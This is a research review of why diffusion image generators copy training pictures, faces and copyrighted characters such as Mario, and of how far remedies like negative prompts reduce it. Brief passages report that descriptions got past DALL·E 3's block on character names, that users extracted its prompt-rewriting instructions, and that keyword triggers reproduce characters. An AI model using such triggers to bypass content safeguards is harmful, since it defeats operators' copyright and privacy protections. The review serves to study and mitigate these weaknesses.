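*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) sorts the explanations into three groups: network capacity, the training process, and architecture.

The simplest factor is capacity, since a network with too few parameters can't store everything it sees. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied this with artificial data drawn from a known number of clusters. They compared two hypothetical denoisers, one that stores as many training items as a network of the given size can hold and one that stores only the clusters, as a handful of prototypes. They predicted that a real network would copy whenever the item-storing denoiser had the lower squared error on the training data, and this accurately predicted the size at which trained networks began copying.

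But many networks in practical use are large enough to memorize their training pictures and still don't. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, traced this to the length of training. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. The outputs became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began at roughly 300 steps per training picture, or about 300,000 steps for a set of 1,000 faces and nearly 10 million for the largest set. Stopping training between those two points gives good pictures and no copies.

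Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying is delayed in proportion to the size of the set, even when the network trains on the entire set at every step. All the networks had then seen each picture equally often, so the delay can't be due simply to seeing each picture less often in a larger set. Their explanation is that the ideal denoiser has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular sample. Neural networks learn smooth functions first. Above a certain set size, which depends on the network, they never learn the jagged part.

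Marion and Wu think this result mostly settles why large models don't copy, because copying takes so long to set in that training ends first. They think the open question is what a model learns before that point. They also found that a common check on outputs, the statistical distance between a batch of outputs and a batch of real pictures, doesn't detect copying. The distance was nearly the same whether or not the real pictures came from the training set, even while the model was shifting from new pictures to copies.

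Kamb and Ganguli's explanation is based on architecture. Many image networks are convolutional, which means that each output pixel depends only on nearby pixels and the same filters apply everywhere in the picture. With the second restriction alone, a denoiser could produce only shifted copies of training pictures. With both restrictions, the best possible denoiser is still a weighted average over the training data, but the weights are calculated separately for each small patch of the picture. One patch may therefore become a dog's ear from one training picture while another becomes a tail from a different one. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally and can form an enormous number of new pictures.

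Kamb and Ganguli could calculate the mosaic for a given starting noise without training a network, apart from tuning the patch size at each noise level. They compared it with the images trained networks produced from the same noise. On four sets of pictures, their best version had a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also explains why diffusion models produce figures with the wrong number of limbs, a well-known flaw. Late in the process, distant patches no longer influence each other, so nothing constrains the total number of limbs.

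This sort of model is an exemplar model of parts. Every patch comes from the training set even if the whole picture resembles nothing in it, much as the students in Jern and Kemp's study built new genomes out of familiar pairs of letters. A test that compares whole pictures would miss this copying. But the theory fits less well ($r^2$ of about 0.77 on CIFAR-10) when the network has attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. The networks in large commercial generators have attention layers.

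Small changes to a network's architecture can affect whether it copies its training images or produces new ones. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of one popular network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times before enlarging it again, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four shrinking stages the network mostly copied, and with two it produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the results. They conclude that neither the data nor the network's focus on nearby pixels is enough to explain the new pictures, and that diffusion models succeed only when the architecture happens to suit the data.

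Levine and Weiss also identified an architecture that behaves like a textbook prototype model. A linear denoiser, which can only add and multiply by fixed numbers, keeps only the average and covariances of its training set, and its outputs follow a single bell curve with those values. To demonstrate this, they trained one linear denoiser on faces and a second on pictures generated by the first. The two gave very similar pictures from the same noise, although they had no training picture in common. Diffusion models can therefore behave like prototype models, exemplar models or something in between, depending partly on their architecture.

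### Basins around training pictures

A diffusion model can be pictured as a landscape in which probable pictures lie in hollows and the unfinished picture rolls downhill. A basin is the area that drains into one hollow. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) defines a memorization basin more strictly, as a region from which the unfinished picture will end as a copy even if someone nudges it by a limited amount at every remaining step. In the one-pixel example, a nudge of 0.1 towards 1 would have changed the outcome at $\sigma = 0.25$ but not at $\sigma = 0.125$, because by then the pixel is already in the basin around 0.

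Dodson and colleagues found that medium noise levels also determine whether real models copy a training picture. They used one network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, which copied in 92.2% of its outputs, and another trained on all 50,000, which never copied. Substituting the second network for the first only at medium noise levels reduced copying from 92.2% to zero, and the opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise levels had almost no effect.

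Even the network that copied its training pictures didn't match the ideal denoiser. When Dodson and colleagues gave it unseen pictures with very little noise, it almost never turned them into training pictures, whereas the ideal denoiser nearly always does. A model can therefore reproduce its training pictures without fitting them perfectly.

In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) had some success with a remedy that these results suggest. For the high-noise part of the process, they trained only on pictures they had already added noise to, so the network learned fine detail from the clean pictures but not their overall layout. With training sets as small as 300 faces, this reduced copying without making the outputs worse.

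Basins can form well before anyone sees a copy. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry*, followed a network that trained on 1,024 faces. Its error on unseen faces was lowest at 45,000 steps. By 65,000 steps, the pull towards training faces had become measurably stronger than the pull towards unseen ones. The first copy appeared at 90,000 steps, and copies made up more than 1% of outputs only at 155,000. (Bonnaire and colleagues' rule of 300 steps per picture would have put the first copies at about 300,000, so such figures don't carry over from one setup to another.)

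Verma and colleagues searched for basins that ordinary generation misses by adding a little noise to a model's outputs, removing it, and repeating this hundreds of times. For a network trained on 4,096 faces, 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies of training pictures, but after 500 rounds more than 30% were. A model can evidently store many training pictures that it rarely produces in ordinary generation.

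The same procedure also found basins that match no training picture. In a network trained on 8,192 CIFAR-10 pictures, after repeated rounds of noise, these basins held 50.9% of the outputs at 49,500 training steps, 16.0% at 83,000, and under 1% at 200,000. The early ones were mostly stripes and patches of colour, but some of the later ones contained recognisable objects. So a picture that a model keeps producing may not be a stored exemplar, and showing that it is one requires finding the original. However, these basins trapped outputs only under repeated noising, and Verma and colleagues don't know how they arise.

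A subtler dependence on the training set appears even earlier. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with separate sets of 1,024 faces, but tracked the agreement between networks throughout training. From the same noise, the networks' outputs first grew more alike and then drifted apart, each towards its own training faces. The drift began while the error on unseen faces was still falling. By the time that error reached its minimum, when developers commonly stop training, some outputs shared features with their nearest training face, though fewer than one in 1,000 outputs counted as copies under the one-third rule.

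Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain the drift by the order in which a network learns features. It first learns coarse structure, which is much the same whichever sample of faces it trains on. The finer features it learns later depend increasingly on which faces were in the sample. Learning them can still improve the network's performance on unseen faces, which is why the error keeps falling even as the model depends more on particular training items.

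### Labels, including meaningless ones

A request for a category adds a condition, and conditions make copying more common. Gu and colleagues found that their network copied more when they gave it the ten CIFAR-10 labels, such as "dog", along with the pictures. Copying rose just as much when they assigned labels at random, so the increase did not depend on the labels carrying information about the pictures.

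Copying depended on the number of labels. With 5,000 pictures, about 10% of outputs were copies when all the pictures shared one label, and over 90% were copies when the pictures were randomly divided among 1,000 labels, or about five per label. When each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures had its own label, more than 65% of outputs were copies, though the same network produced no copies when trained without labels.

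The ideal denoiser shows why a meaningless label can have this effect. Given a label, it averages only the pictures with that label, whether or not they have anything else in common. If the label is unique, the average is just the one picture that has it. Gu and colleagues add that each picture becomes strongly associated with its label, which makes the picture easier to reproduce later.

They also tried words. They continued the training of Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from billions of pictures, on small sets of photographs from ten classes. In one version every photograph had the caption "a picture", and in the other the caption also named the class. These are the shares of outputs that were copies:

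| Photographs in the set | "a picture" | Class named |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22% | 47% |
| 800 | 7.3% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.2% |

Naming the class multiplied the copying by roughly two to four, depending on the size of the set. But 1,000 photographs with class names, about 100 per class, led to less copying than 400 without. If the model had behaved like ten separate models, each trained on a tenth of the photographs, the 1,000 should have led to more. The classes share one network, and what it learns from one class evidently affects the others.

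More specific conditions increase copying more. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), which tested models that generate 3D objects instead of pictures, reports more copying with 16 narrow classes than with six broad ones, and more with paragraph-long captions than with short phrases. On this evidence, a short category request should be among the safer prompts, but a prompt's length is only a rough guide to how many stored items fit it. "A dog on a beach" fits a vast number of pictures, while "videogame, plumber" is just as short but fits few characters.

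These experiments differ from ordinary use because they generated images from the same labels the network had seen in training, whereas a user's prompt is often worded unlike any training caption. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) points out that class labels also differ from captions because many pictures share a class, and warns that results for class labels may not carry over to models in which each item has its own condition. A new prompt could fall between several captions and draw on all of them, or be close enough to one to reproduce its picture.

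### Nearness and sparsity

The exemplar account predicts that outputs will lie closer to the training pictures than unseen pictures do. For whole pictures, this holds when the training set is small but not when it is large. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks, trained on large sets with no pictures in common, generated the same new face. But set size can't be the whole explanation, since the network with 50,000 unique labels also copied. Nearness seems to result largely from having few training pictures relevant to a particular output.

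*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) develops a theory along these lines. It starts from the number of the $P$ training pictures expected to lie within a certain distance of a possible picture. If a randomly chosen picture lies that close with probability $p$, the expected number is $P \times p$. With 10,000 training pictures and a probability of one in 1,000, there should be ten neighbours, and the model can blend them into something new. With a probability of one in a million, the expected number is 0.01, so the neighbourhood is almost certainly empty. The rare training picture that does fall in such a region has no neighbours to be blended with, and the model copies it.

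For pictures with many pixels, the change is abrupt. Merger and Goldt write $P = e^{\alpha N}$ and $p \approx e^{\nu N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values in a picture. The expected number of neighbours is then

$$P\,p \approx e^{(\alpha+\nu)N},$$

which for large $N$ is either enormous or practically zero, depending on whether $\alpha + \nu$ is positive or negative. One model can therefore copy in some regions and invent in others.

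Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. Isolated training pictures were the most likely to be copied, and as the training set grew, copying disappeared from dense regions before sparse ones. An isolated picture could pass the one-third rule too easily, because its second-nearest neighbour is far away in any case. To account for this, Merger and Goldt made the same measurement on unseen pictures for comparison.

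They also found more copying in classes whose members vary more. This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Gu and colleagues, who found that copying became slightly harder to produce when they mixed a more varied collection of dog pictures into the CIFAR-10 dogs. The two groups may have measured different things. Varied pictures include more isolated examples to copy, but they also take up more of a network's capacity, so the network can memorize nearly all of them only if the set is smaller.

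These results don't separate the number of pictures in a category from the number of distinct ones, a distinction that matters for a famous character. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) tests it directly in a close relative of diffusion models. Its 75 training runs varied how often a target picture appeared and how many distinct pictures shared its class, while keeping the total size of the training set fixed. A further experiment varied the number of distinct pictures without changing how many training entries they filled. At a given number of repetitions, the target was harder to extract when its class contained more distinct pictures, and repeating the same few other pictures did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

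This is the best support so far for the sparsity prediction, although it concerns exact copies of pictures, and models usually draw Mario in a new pose. If characters behave the same way, adding pictures of many other video-game plumbers to the training set would protect against collapse, but adding thousands more pictures of Mario would not.

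## Stable Diffusion: captions that return one photograph, names that return one face

The networks that copied in those experiments were small and learned from a few thousand pictures, whereas Stable Diffusion learned from billions. Outsiders can check it for copies because its training pictures and captions came from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. Most of the detailed evidence concerns version 1.4, from 2022. That model is old, but most developers of newer generators haven't fully disclosed their training data.

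### A search through 175 million pictures

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, ran the first large search for copies of training pictures. From 160 million training pictures, they chose the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates, which they thought were most likely to be reproduced. They then generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all.

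Since different starting noise normally gives different pictures, the researchers suspected a copy if at least ten of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical, and compared it with the training data. They measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ as

$$\ell(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and $d$ is the number of values. A distance of 0.15 or less counted as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, and the copy of the Lotz photograph was 0.031 from the original.

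They found 94 copies by this rule and 109 by eye, or about one for every 3,200 captions. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person. Since ten out of 500 is only 2%, a picture could qualify even if its caption nearly always produced something else. The search therefore showed that the model had stored these pictures, but not that it usually produced them when given their captions.

Most of the copied pictures occurred at least 100 times in the training data, partly because the method only tried captions of heavily duplicated pictures. To test whether rare pictures could be copied too, Nasr and colleagues tried the 10,000 training pictures that least resembled their neighbours and got no copies from Stable Diffusion. But Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures they tried, each of which occurred only once in its training data. It also reproduced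 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in that data. Duplication evidently makes copying much more likely but isn't necessary for it.

### Captions as keys

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, prompted Stable Diffusion with 9,000 randomly chosen training captions. They scored each output's similarity to training pictures with a network built to detect copies. About 1.9% of outputs scored above 0.5, the level at which copying became common. The true share is probably higher, because they searched less than 1% of the training data.

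None of the outputs matched the picture whose caption was used as the prompt, but many reproduced an object or a background from another picture. For example, prompts that ended in "Canvas Wall Art Print" returned one particular sofa about 20% of the time, with different art on the wall above it. The model had apparently learned to associate the phrase, which occurs in thousands of captions, with the sofa in the pictures.

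In a second study, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), the same group found about 50 pictures that each occurred at least 250 times in a portion of LAION. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some of them closely, but only those whose duplicates also had similar captions.

Somepalli and colleagues then trained a later version, 2.1, further on small sets of pictures with different kinds of caption. Copying was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own description. Giving each picture a unique random string of words led to less copying than giving it a description. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves a particular item from the model's memory, and their results suggest that such a caption works best when it also describes the picture.

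In another experiment, researchers repeated pictures during training. When the caption stayed the same, more repetition led to more copying. When each picture had 20 different captions, copying fell as repetition increased. How often a picture appears in training is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt will return it, unless its captions stay much the same.

### What guidance adds

On the idealised account given earlier, guidance multiplies the advantage of whichever picture best fits the prompt, which may be a training photograph. Lowering its strength $w$ should therefore make copying less likely, but the pictures will also follow the prompt less closely. Lowering $w$ won't help if the network's captioned estimate already leads to the photograph at $w = 1$.

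The timing of guidance also matters. In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024), Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the gap between the network's noise estimates with and without the caption. The gap stays small throughout for ordinary prompts but is large from the beginning for prompts that return a copy. Guidance amplifies this early gap, steering many different starting noises into the same basin.

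They then set $w$ to zero for the early steps, so the program ignored the prompt during them. After a while the gap suddenly shrank, and guidance no longer led to the copy. The steps count down from 1,000, and the program takes them 20 at a time. For one prompt, a headline about a musician's radio show, starting guidance at step 779 produced the stored picture, but starting it at step 759 produced a new one. If guidance started very late, the pictures no longer matched the prompt well.

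This remedy only partly works. Jain and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 return copies, reversing guidance in the early steps to push the picture out of the basin sooner. The average similarity to training pictures fell from 0.55 to 0.26. But the most similar 5% of outputs still scored above 0.87, compared with 0.93 before, so some were still nearly exact copies.

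Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, used the same 500 prompts but changed how the network processes them. In the early steps they spread its attention from single words to neighbouring ones, and in all steps they gave the prompt's words more weight overall. The outputs became less similar to the training pictures, and they followed the prompt better than those of another method that reduced copying equally. One of the prompts was a headline announcing that Emma Watson would play Belle in a Disney film. Many pictures would suit that headline, and with its attention spread out the model could produce some besides the training picture.

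### Carpets, waves and T-shirts

Online shops often publish one photograph of a room many times with a different carpet in each. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that image generators reproduce the room and vary the carpet. Webster called such outputs template copies, and counted them separately from exact ones:

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Exact copies of a picture with another caption | Template copies |
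|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The numbers for the last two models are probably too low, because Webster tried only prompts selected on Stable Diffusion 1. Removing duplicates seems to prevent most exact copies but far fewer template copies. Software that looks for duplicates doesn't match two pictures if a large area differs.

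Nearly all these prompts were training captions, and many contained names. The results show that the models had stored individual pictures, but a user who asks for a kind of thing doesn't type a training caption or a name. A few of the experiments came closer to category requests. Somepalli and colleagues' first study started from the prompt "A painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai" and removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left. The outputs still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. Their second study ran 100,000 prompts from real users, and 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5. Plain textures caused some false matches, but a request for a flower made of fire on a black background returned a close match to a stored picture of orchids.

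Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) tested category requests directly in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*. They took 108 product phrases, such as "unisex T-shirt", mostly from the category lists of online shops, and added a word or two of description, such as "floral". Forty-three of the phrases made Stable Diffusion 1.4 return at least one stored template, and they found 67 templates in all. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person.

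In these cases a request for a category retrieves a stored picture, but often without collapse. Yarkoni and colleagues saw some stored pictures only once among dozens of outputs for a phrase. They also found that one phrase could return several templates, along with new pictures, and that related phrases such as "duvet cover" and "throw blanket" returned the same templates. Products are especially prone to retrieval because shops attach the same few words to the same few photographs. To see whether ordinary users run into the problem, the researchers took 35 short prompts containing their phrases from public logs, and 15 of them returned a template. But such prompts are rare, with only 818 of the 1.8 million in the Stable Diffusion log containing one of the phrases.

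### A file and a person

Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produces a recognisable picture of him. Nasr and colleagues didn't count this as a copy, because even the nearest training photographs were more than 0.3 away, over twice the distance allowed for a copy. Obama, like Darth Vader earlier, is a stored person, which means only his face has to reappear. When the model has stored a file, the pose, crop and background reappear too. A template is in between, since the room reappears but the carpet changes.

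Methods that keep a model from copying a particular photograph may not keep it from copying a person's face. Software that removes duplicates leaves in a thousand different photographs of Obama. Their varied captions should make each photograph harder to retrieve, but may do little to keep the model from reproducing his face, because nearly all the captions contain his name. Consistent with this, *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for image generators, reports that diffusion models reproduced the concepts in training pictures more strongly than the pixels.

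### How many photographs a likeness takes

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a person or an artist's style. They collected 400 names each of celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For every name they generated 1,000 pictures, 200 from each of five prompts such as "X's face portrait".

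They then counted the training pictures of each person. Only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned someone showed that person (or, for artists, that artist's style), so the researchers removed the rest using face recognition for people and a similar network for art styles. They gave each name an imitation score by comparing the generated pictures with the real ones.

Finally, they arranged the names by number of training pictures and looked for the point at which the scores jumped. In its simplest form, change-point detection chooses the position $k$ that minimises

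$$\sum_{i \le k}(s_i-\bar s_{\text{before}})^2 + \sum_{i>k}(s_i-\bar s_{\text{after}})^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th name and the barred terms are the average scores before and after the split. The algorithm they used can find several such points, and they took the first as the threshold:

| Set | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
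| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical artists | 112 | 185 |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 |

Verma, Rassin and colleagues summarise the threshold as 200 to 600 training pictures, which fits their results for faces better than those for art styles. They also asked 15 people to rate the likeness of generated pictures of 40 celebrities. The ratings matched the method's prediction of whether a celebrity was above or below the threshold in 82.5% of cases. But the threshold marks only where likeness begins, and the most accurate faces were of people with far more training pictures.

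A direct test would require training the model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person, at an estimated cost of $10 million. Comparing different people in a finished model is much cheaper but requires three assumptions. The first is that the people in a set are interchangeable, so the result for someone with 300 pictures is what anyone else in the set would have had with 300. The second is that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the likeness. The third is that every picture of a person contributes equally.

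The last assumption fails for some people. The model can't draw Cacee Cobb, although she appears in 706 training pictures, well above the threshold. She is alone in only six of them. Politicians with few pictures are alone in about twice as many as comparable celebrities, and the researchers suspect that this is why politicians have a lower threshold. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception in the other direction, because the model drew her well despite only 172 pictures under that name. But she had been undercounted, as the training data had another 12,177 pictures under "Thandie Newton".

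### Newer models

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,269 names from Wikipedia on two versions each of Stable Diffusion XL and its newer competitor Flux. All four models tended to produce better likenesses of more famous people. The correlation between fame, measured by page views, and likeness was 0.36 to 0.53, so fame accounted for only 13 to 28% of the variation. Page views are a rough substitute for the number of training pictures of each person, which could be more strongly related to likeness. The Flux models reproduced faces less faithfully, perhaps because their developers rewrote captions or removed names, but nobody outside the company knows.

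The researchers also altered each name slightly, turning Jodie Foster into "Jolie Fuster". For names it had not learned to link to a particular face, the basic version of Stable Diffusion XL drew ordinary faces that suited the name's apparent background. These faces varied more from one attempt to the next than those of people it had learned. The average face was nearly the same for unlearned names that suggested similar backgrounds.

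Newer models also copy pictures less readily, but they still do it. Yarkoni and colleagues got recognisable templates from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, though fewer than from older models and usually with changes. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) lists ten training pictures that Midjourney 6 appears to have memorized. Autoregressive image models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports that one such model reproduced 698 training pictures when given the beginning of each. The beginning of a picture is an even more specific cue than a caption, so this result is weak evidence about requests for a kind of thing.

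### Does the most frequent individual win?

The evidence supports part of the frequency prediction. The model is more likely to reproduce pictures and people that appear more often in its training data. But on the simplest exemplar account, one stored picture of a person should be enough, since nobody else fits the name, and the threshold for faces suggests that the model needs more than one.

An exemplar theorist could answer that a name also weakly resembles millions of pictures of strangers. If their combined weight is $B$, a person with $n$ pictures should appear in a share

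$$\frac{n}{n+B}$$

of outputs. With $B = 300$, someone with 30 pictures would appear 9% of the time, someone with 300 half the time, and someone with 3,000 about 91% of the time. That resembles the observed rise. It also implies that the face drawn for an unknown name belongs to some stored stranger. Alper and colleagues describe these faces as invented, and the shared average face for similar names looks more like the work of a prototype. However, they didn't compare the faces with the training data, so they can't rule out strangers.

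The formula used earlier treats all views of an individual as equally far from the prompt, but the results on captions require giving less weight to views whose captions differ from the prompt. With a sensitivity of 2, a hundred copies of a picture with captions at distance 1 would count about as much as 14 copies whose captions match the prompt exactly. This change explains why varied captions weaken copying, but not why copying fell when Somepalli and colleagues repeated the pictures more often.

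These results leave largely untested the prediction's central claim that, when several individuals fit a prompt, the model returns the one most frequent in its training data. A name or a full caption usually fits only one individual. The product phrases fit many pictures, but Yarkoni and colleagues didn't measure whether the most common template appeared most often in the output. A proper test needs a prompt that fits several stored individuals about equally well, a count of each one's training pictures, and a count of how often each appears in the output.

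## "Video-game plumber": image generators and Mario

Unlike a name, the prompt "videogame, plumber" could describe many different characters. Luxi He and colleagues studied prompts like this for 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They tested five image generators (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion. Most of their results come from Playground, which produced the best pictures.

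Comparing pixels would miss Mario in a new pose, so the researchers showed each output to GPT-4V, a language model that accepts pictures, and asked whether it contained a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the researchers also labelled 200 pictures by hand, and GPT-4V's answers matched the majority label for 82.5% of them. When its instructions named the character to look for, only 69% matched. Because about one answer in six was wrong, small differences between prompts mean little, but the main differences are large.

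### Characters without their names

Given only a character's name, Playground drew about 60% of the 50 characters recognisably. GPT-4 then wrote descriptions of the characters, each about 60 words long, without their names. These descriptions produced about 48% of the characters in one comparison and 42% in another.

The researchers also looked for shorter triggers. They had GPT-4 suggest 50 keywords for each character, such as details of clothing, and tried several ways of choosing among them. The best method was to choose the keywords that appeared with the character's name in the most LAION image captions. Five keywords chosen this way produced about 20 of the 50 characters, nearly as many as the descriptions did, and 20 keywords produced more.

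Some of the descriptions also got past DALL·E 3's block on characters' names and returned the character anyway.

### Why captions predict the trigger

He and colleagues made the same counts in three large text-only collections, and the resulting keywords were mostly less effective. They attribute this to image generators usually learning from captioned pictures like LAION's, not from plain text.

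A caption also ties its words to a picture. If many captions for pictures of Mario contain "plumber", the network learns to draw his cap and moustache in response to that word, even when his name is missing. A web article might mention Mario and, several paragraphs later, a company's sales figures. Those words occur in the same document, but the article doesn't tie them to a picture. In the exemplar formula, words from a character's captions shorten the distance between the prompt and the stored views of him.

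Counting the captions a word shares with Mario is a crude way to find a trigger, because it favours words that are common everywhere. Suppose "red" appears in 400 captions that mention Mario and in 10 million overall, while "plumber" appears in 100 that mention him and in 5,000 overall. "Red" has the higher count, but only 0.004% of its captions mention Mario, compared with 2% for "plumber". That percentage is a better guide to what a request for a plumber is likely to return. The simple count probably worked because GPT-4 had already limited the list to words associated with Mario, and because five words together fit far fewer pictures than any one of them.

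### Blocking the favourite

Some services try to avoid copyrighted characters by having a language model rewrite the user's prompt. He and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 and a version of DALL·E's instructions, which users had extracted. When the original prompts were characters' names, rewriting cut the number of characters that Playground drew from about 30 to 14. One rewritten prompt for "Mario" still described him, asking for a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of the top five caption keywords, compared with 0.39 for the rest.

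The researchers combined rewriting with negative prompts, which list what the picture should not contain. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty caption in the guidance formula:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\text{neg}}).$$

The program now exaggerates the difference between what the user asked for and what the operator wants to avoid. He and colleagues used a guidance strength of $w = 3$ for Playground, which makes the guided prediction $3\epsilon_c - 2\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$.

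Using the character's name as a negative prompt had these effects when the researchers didn't rewrite the prompt:

| Prompt | Characters drawn, out of 50 | With the name as a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 caption keywords | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |

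The formula explains why the negative prompt had the least effect when the user had typed Mario's name. If $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$ are the same, the formula reduces to $\epsilon_c$, so the network still draws Mario, but without the extra strengthening from guidance. The negative prompt can have more effect when the user types a description instead. Suppose the description makes Mario ten times as likely as some unknown plumber, while his name, used as the negative prompt, makes him 100 times as likely. On the idealised account of guidance, his odds against the unknown plumber become $10^3/100^2$, or 1 to 10. If the negative prompt were replaced by an empty caption that favoured neither of them, his odds would be 1,000 to 1.

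Combining the two remedies worked much better than either alone. With rewritten prompts, and with the character's name and ten keywords as negative prompts, Playground drew only about four of the 50 characters. The same combination cut the number from 33 to about two for Stable Diffusion XL and from 28 to 11 for VideoFusion. The negative prompt "Copyrighted character" had no effect when the prompt was a name, perhaps because a network can learn what Mario looks like without learning that he belongs to Nintendo.

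A remedy that only made the model draw something irrelevant would be useless, so He and colleagues measured how well each picture fitted the character's general type, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The score is the probability that another model answers yes when asked whether the picture shows that type of character. Pictures generated from the characters' names scored about 0.75. Replacing three letters of each name at random produced mostly unrelated pictures and lowered the score to 0.33. With the combined remedy, the score was 0.81.

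So Playground can draw other cartoon mice and video-game plumbers, though it rarely does unless asked. But the score only checks for one broad trait, and GPT-4 added new details when it rewrote the prompts, so some of the variety came from the language model. The descriptions in the table are better evidence because their wording stayed the same. Adding the character's name as a negative prompt halved the number of characters generated, while the fit stayed at 0.78. At least in those cases, the model had other ways to satisfy the description but was much less likely to draw them than the famous character.

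These results only partly test the replacement prediction, that blocking the favourite makes the next stored individual appear. The pictures in the paper mostly show unfamiliar figures of the right type, which fits a prototype account. But the measurements cover whether the original character disappeared, not who replaced him, and an unfamiliar figure could still come from an obscure game.

### From triggers to ordinary requests

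He and colleagues started from a character and looked for words that would produce it, so their results don't show how often an ordinary request for a plumber or a superhero returns an existing character. Some of the keywords are almost names, and someone who wanted a new superhero would be unlikely to type them. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, 2025) lists examples made by one of He and colleagues' methods. Black Panther's keywords include "Wakanda", his fictional home country, and Batman's include "bat-symbol".

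Later studies have the same limitation. In March 2026 a group at Sony tested 14 widely used image generators on 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. All 14 readily produced recognisable versions of them, though at different rates (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*). Two thirds of the 1,809 prompts left out the name, but a language model had written those to describe a particular character, person or logo, so they test how well a description can stand in for a name.

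*Prompt-Character Divergence* (Wang and Haverals, 2025) included vaguer prompts, such as "blue hedgehog running". Wang and Haverals wrote 20 prompts for each of ten famous characters, ran them on three generators, and had three people judge whether each picture resembled the intended character. They measured how close each prompt was to the character's name using a network that places words and pictures on a common scale. For DeepFloyd IF, their figures work out to 44% resemblance for the half of the prompts furthest from the name and 54% for the closest half. Vague wording evidently did little to prevent resemblance, but the network tended to score ordinary sentences as vague even when they clearly described a character.

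Their results also complicate the frequency prediction. Batman and Spider-Man appeared in 76.7% of the pictures meant to show them, but Pikachu and Tinkerbell in only 20 to 22%, and the number of training pictures didn't explain the difference. Perhaps all ten characters have far more training pictures than the few hundred a generator needs to imitate a face, so further repetition hardly matters. The characters also had different prompts, so the test didn't measure which one a generator would produce most often from the same prompt.

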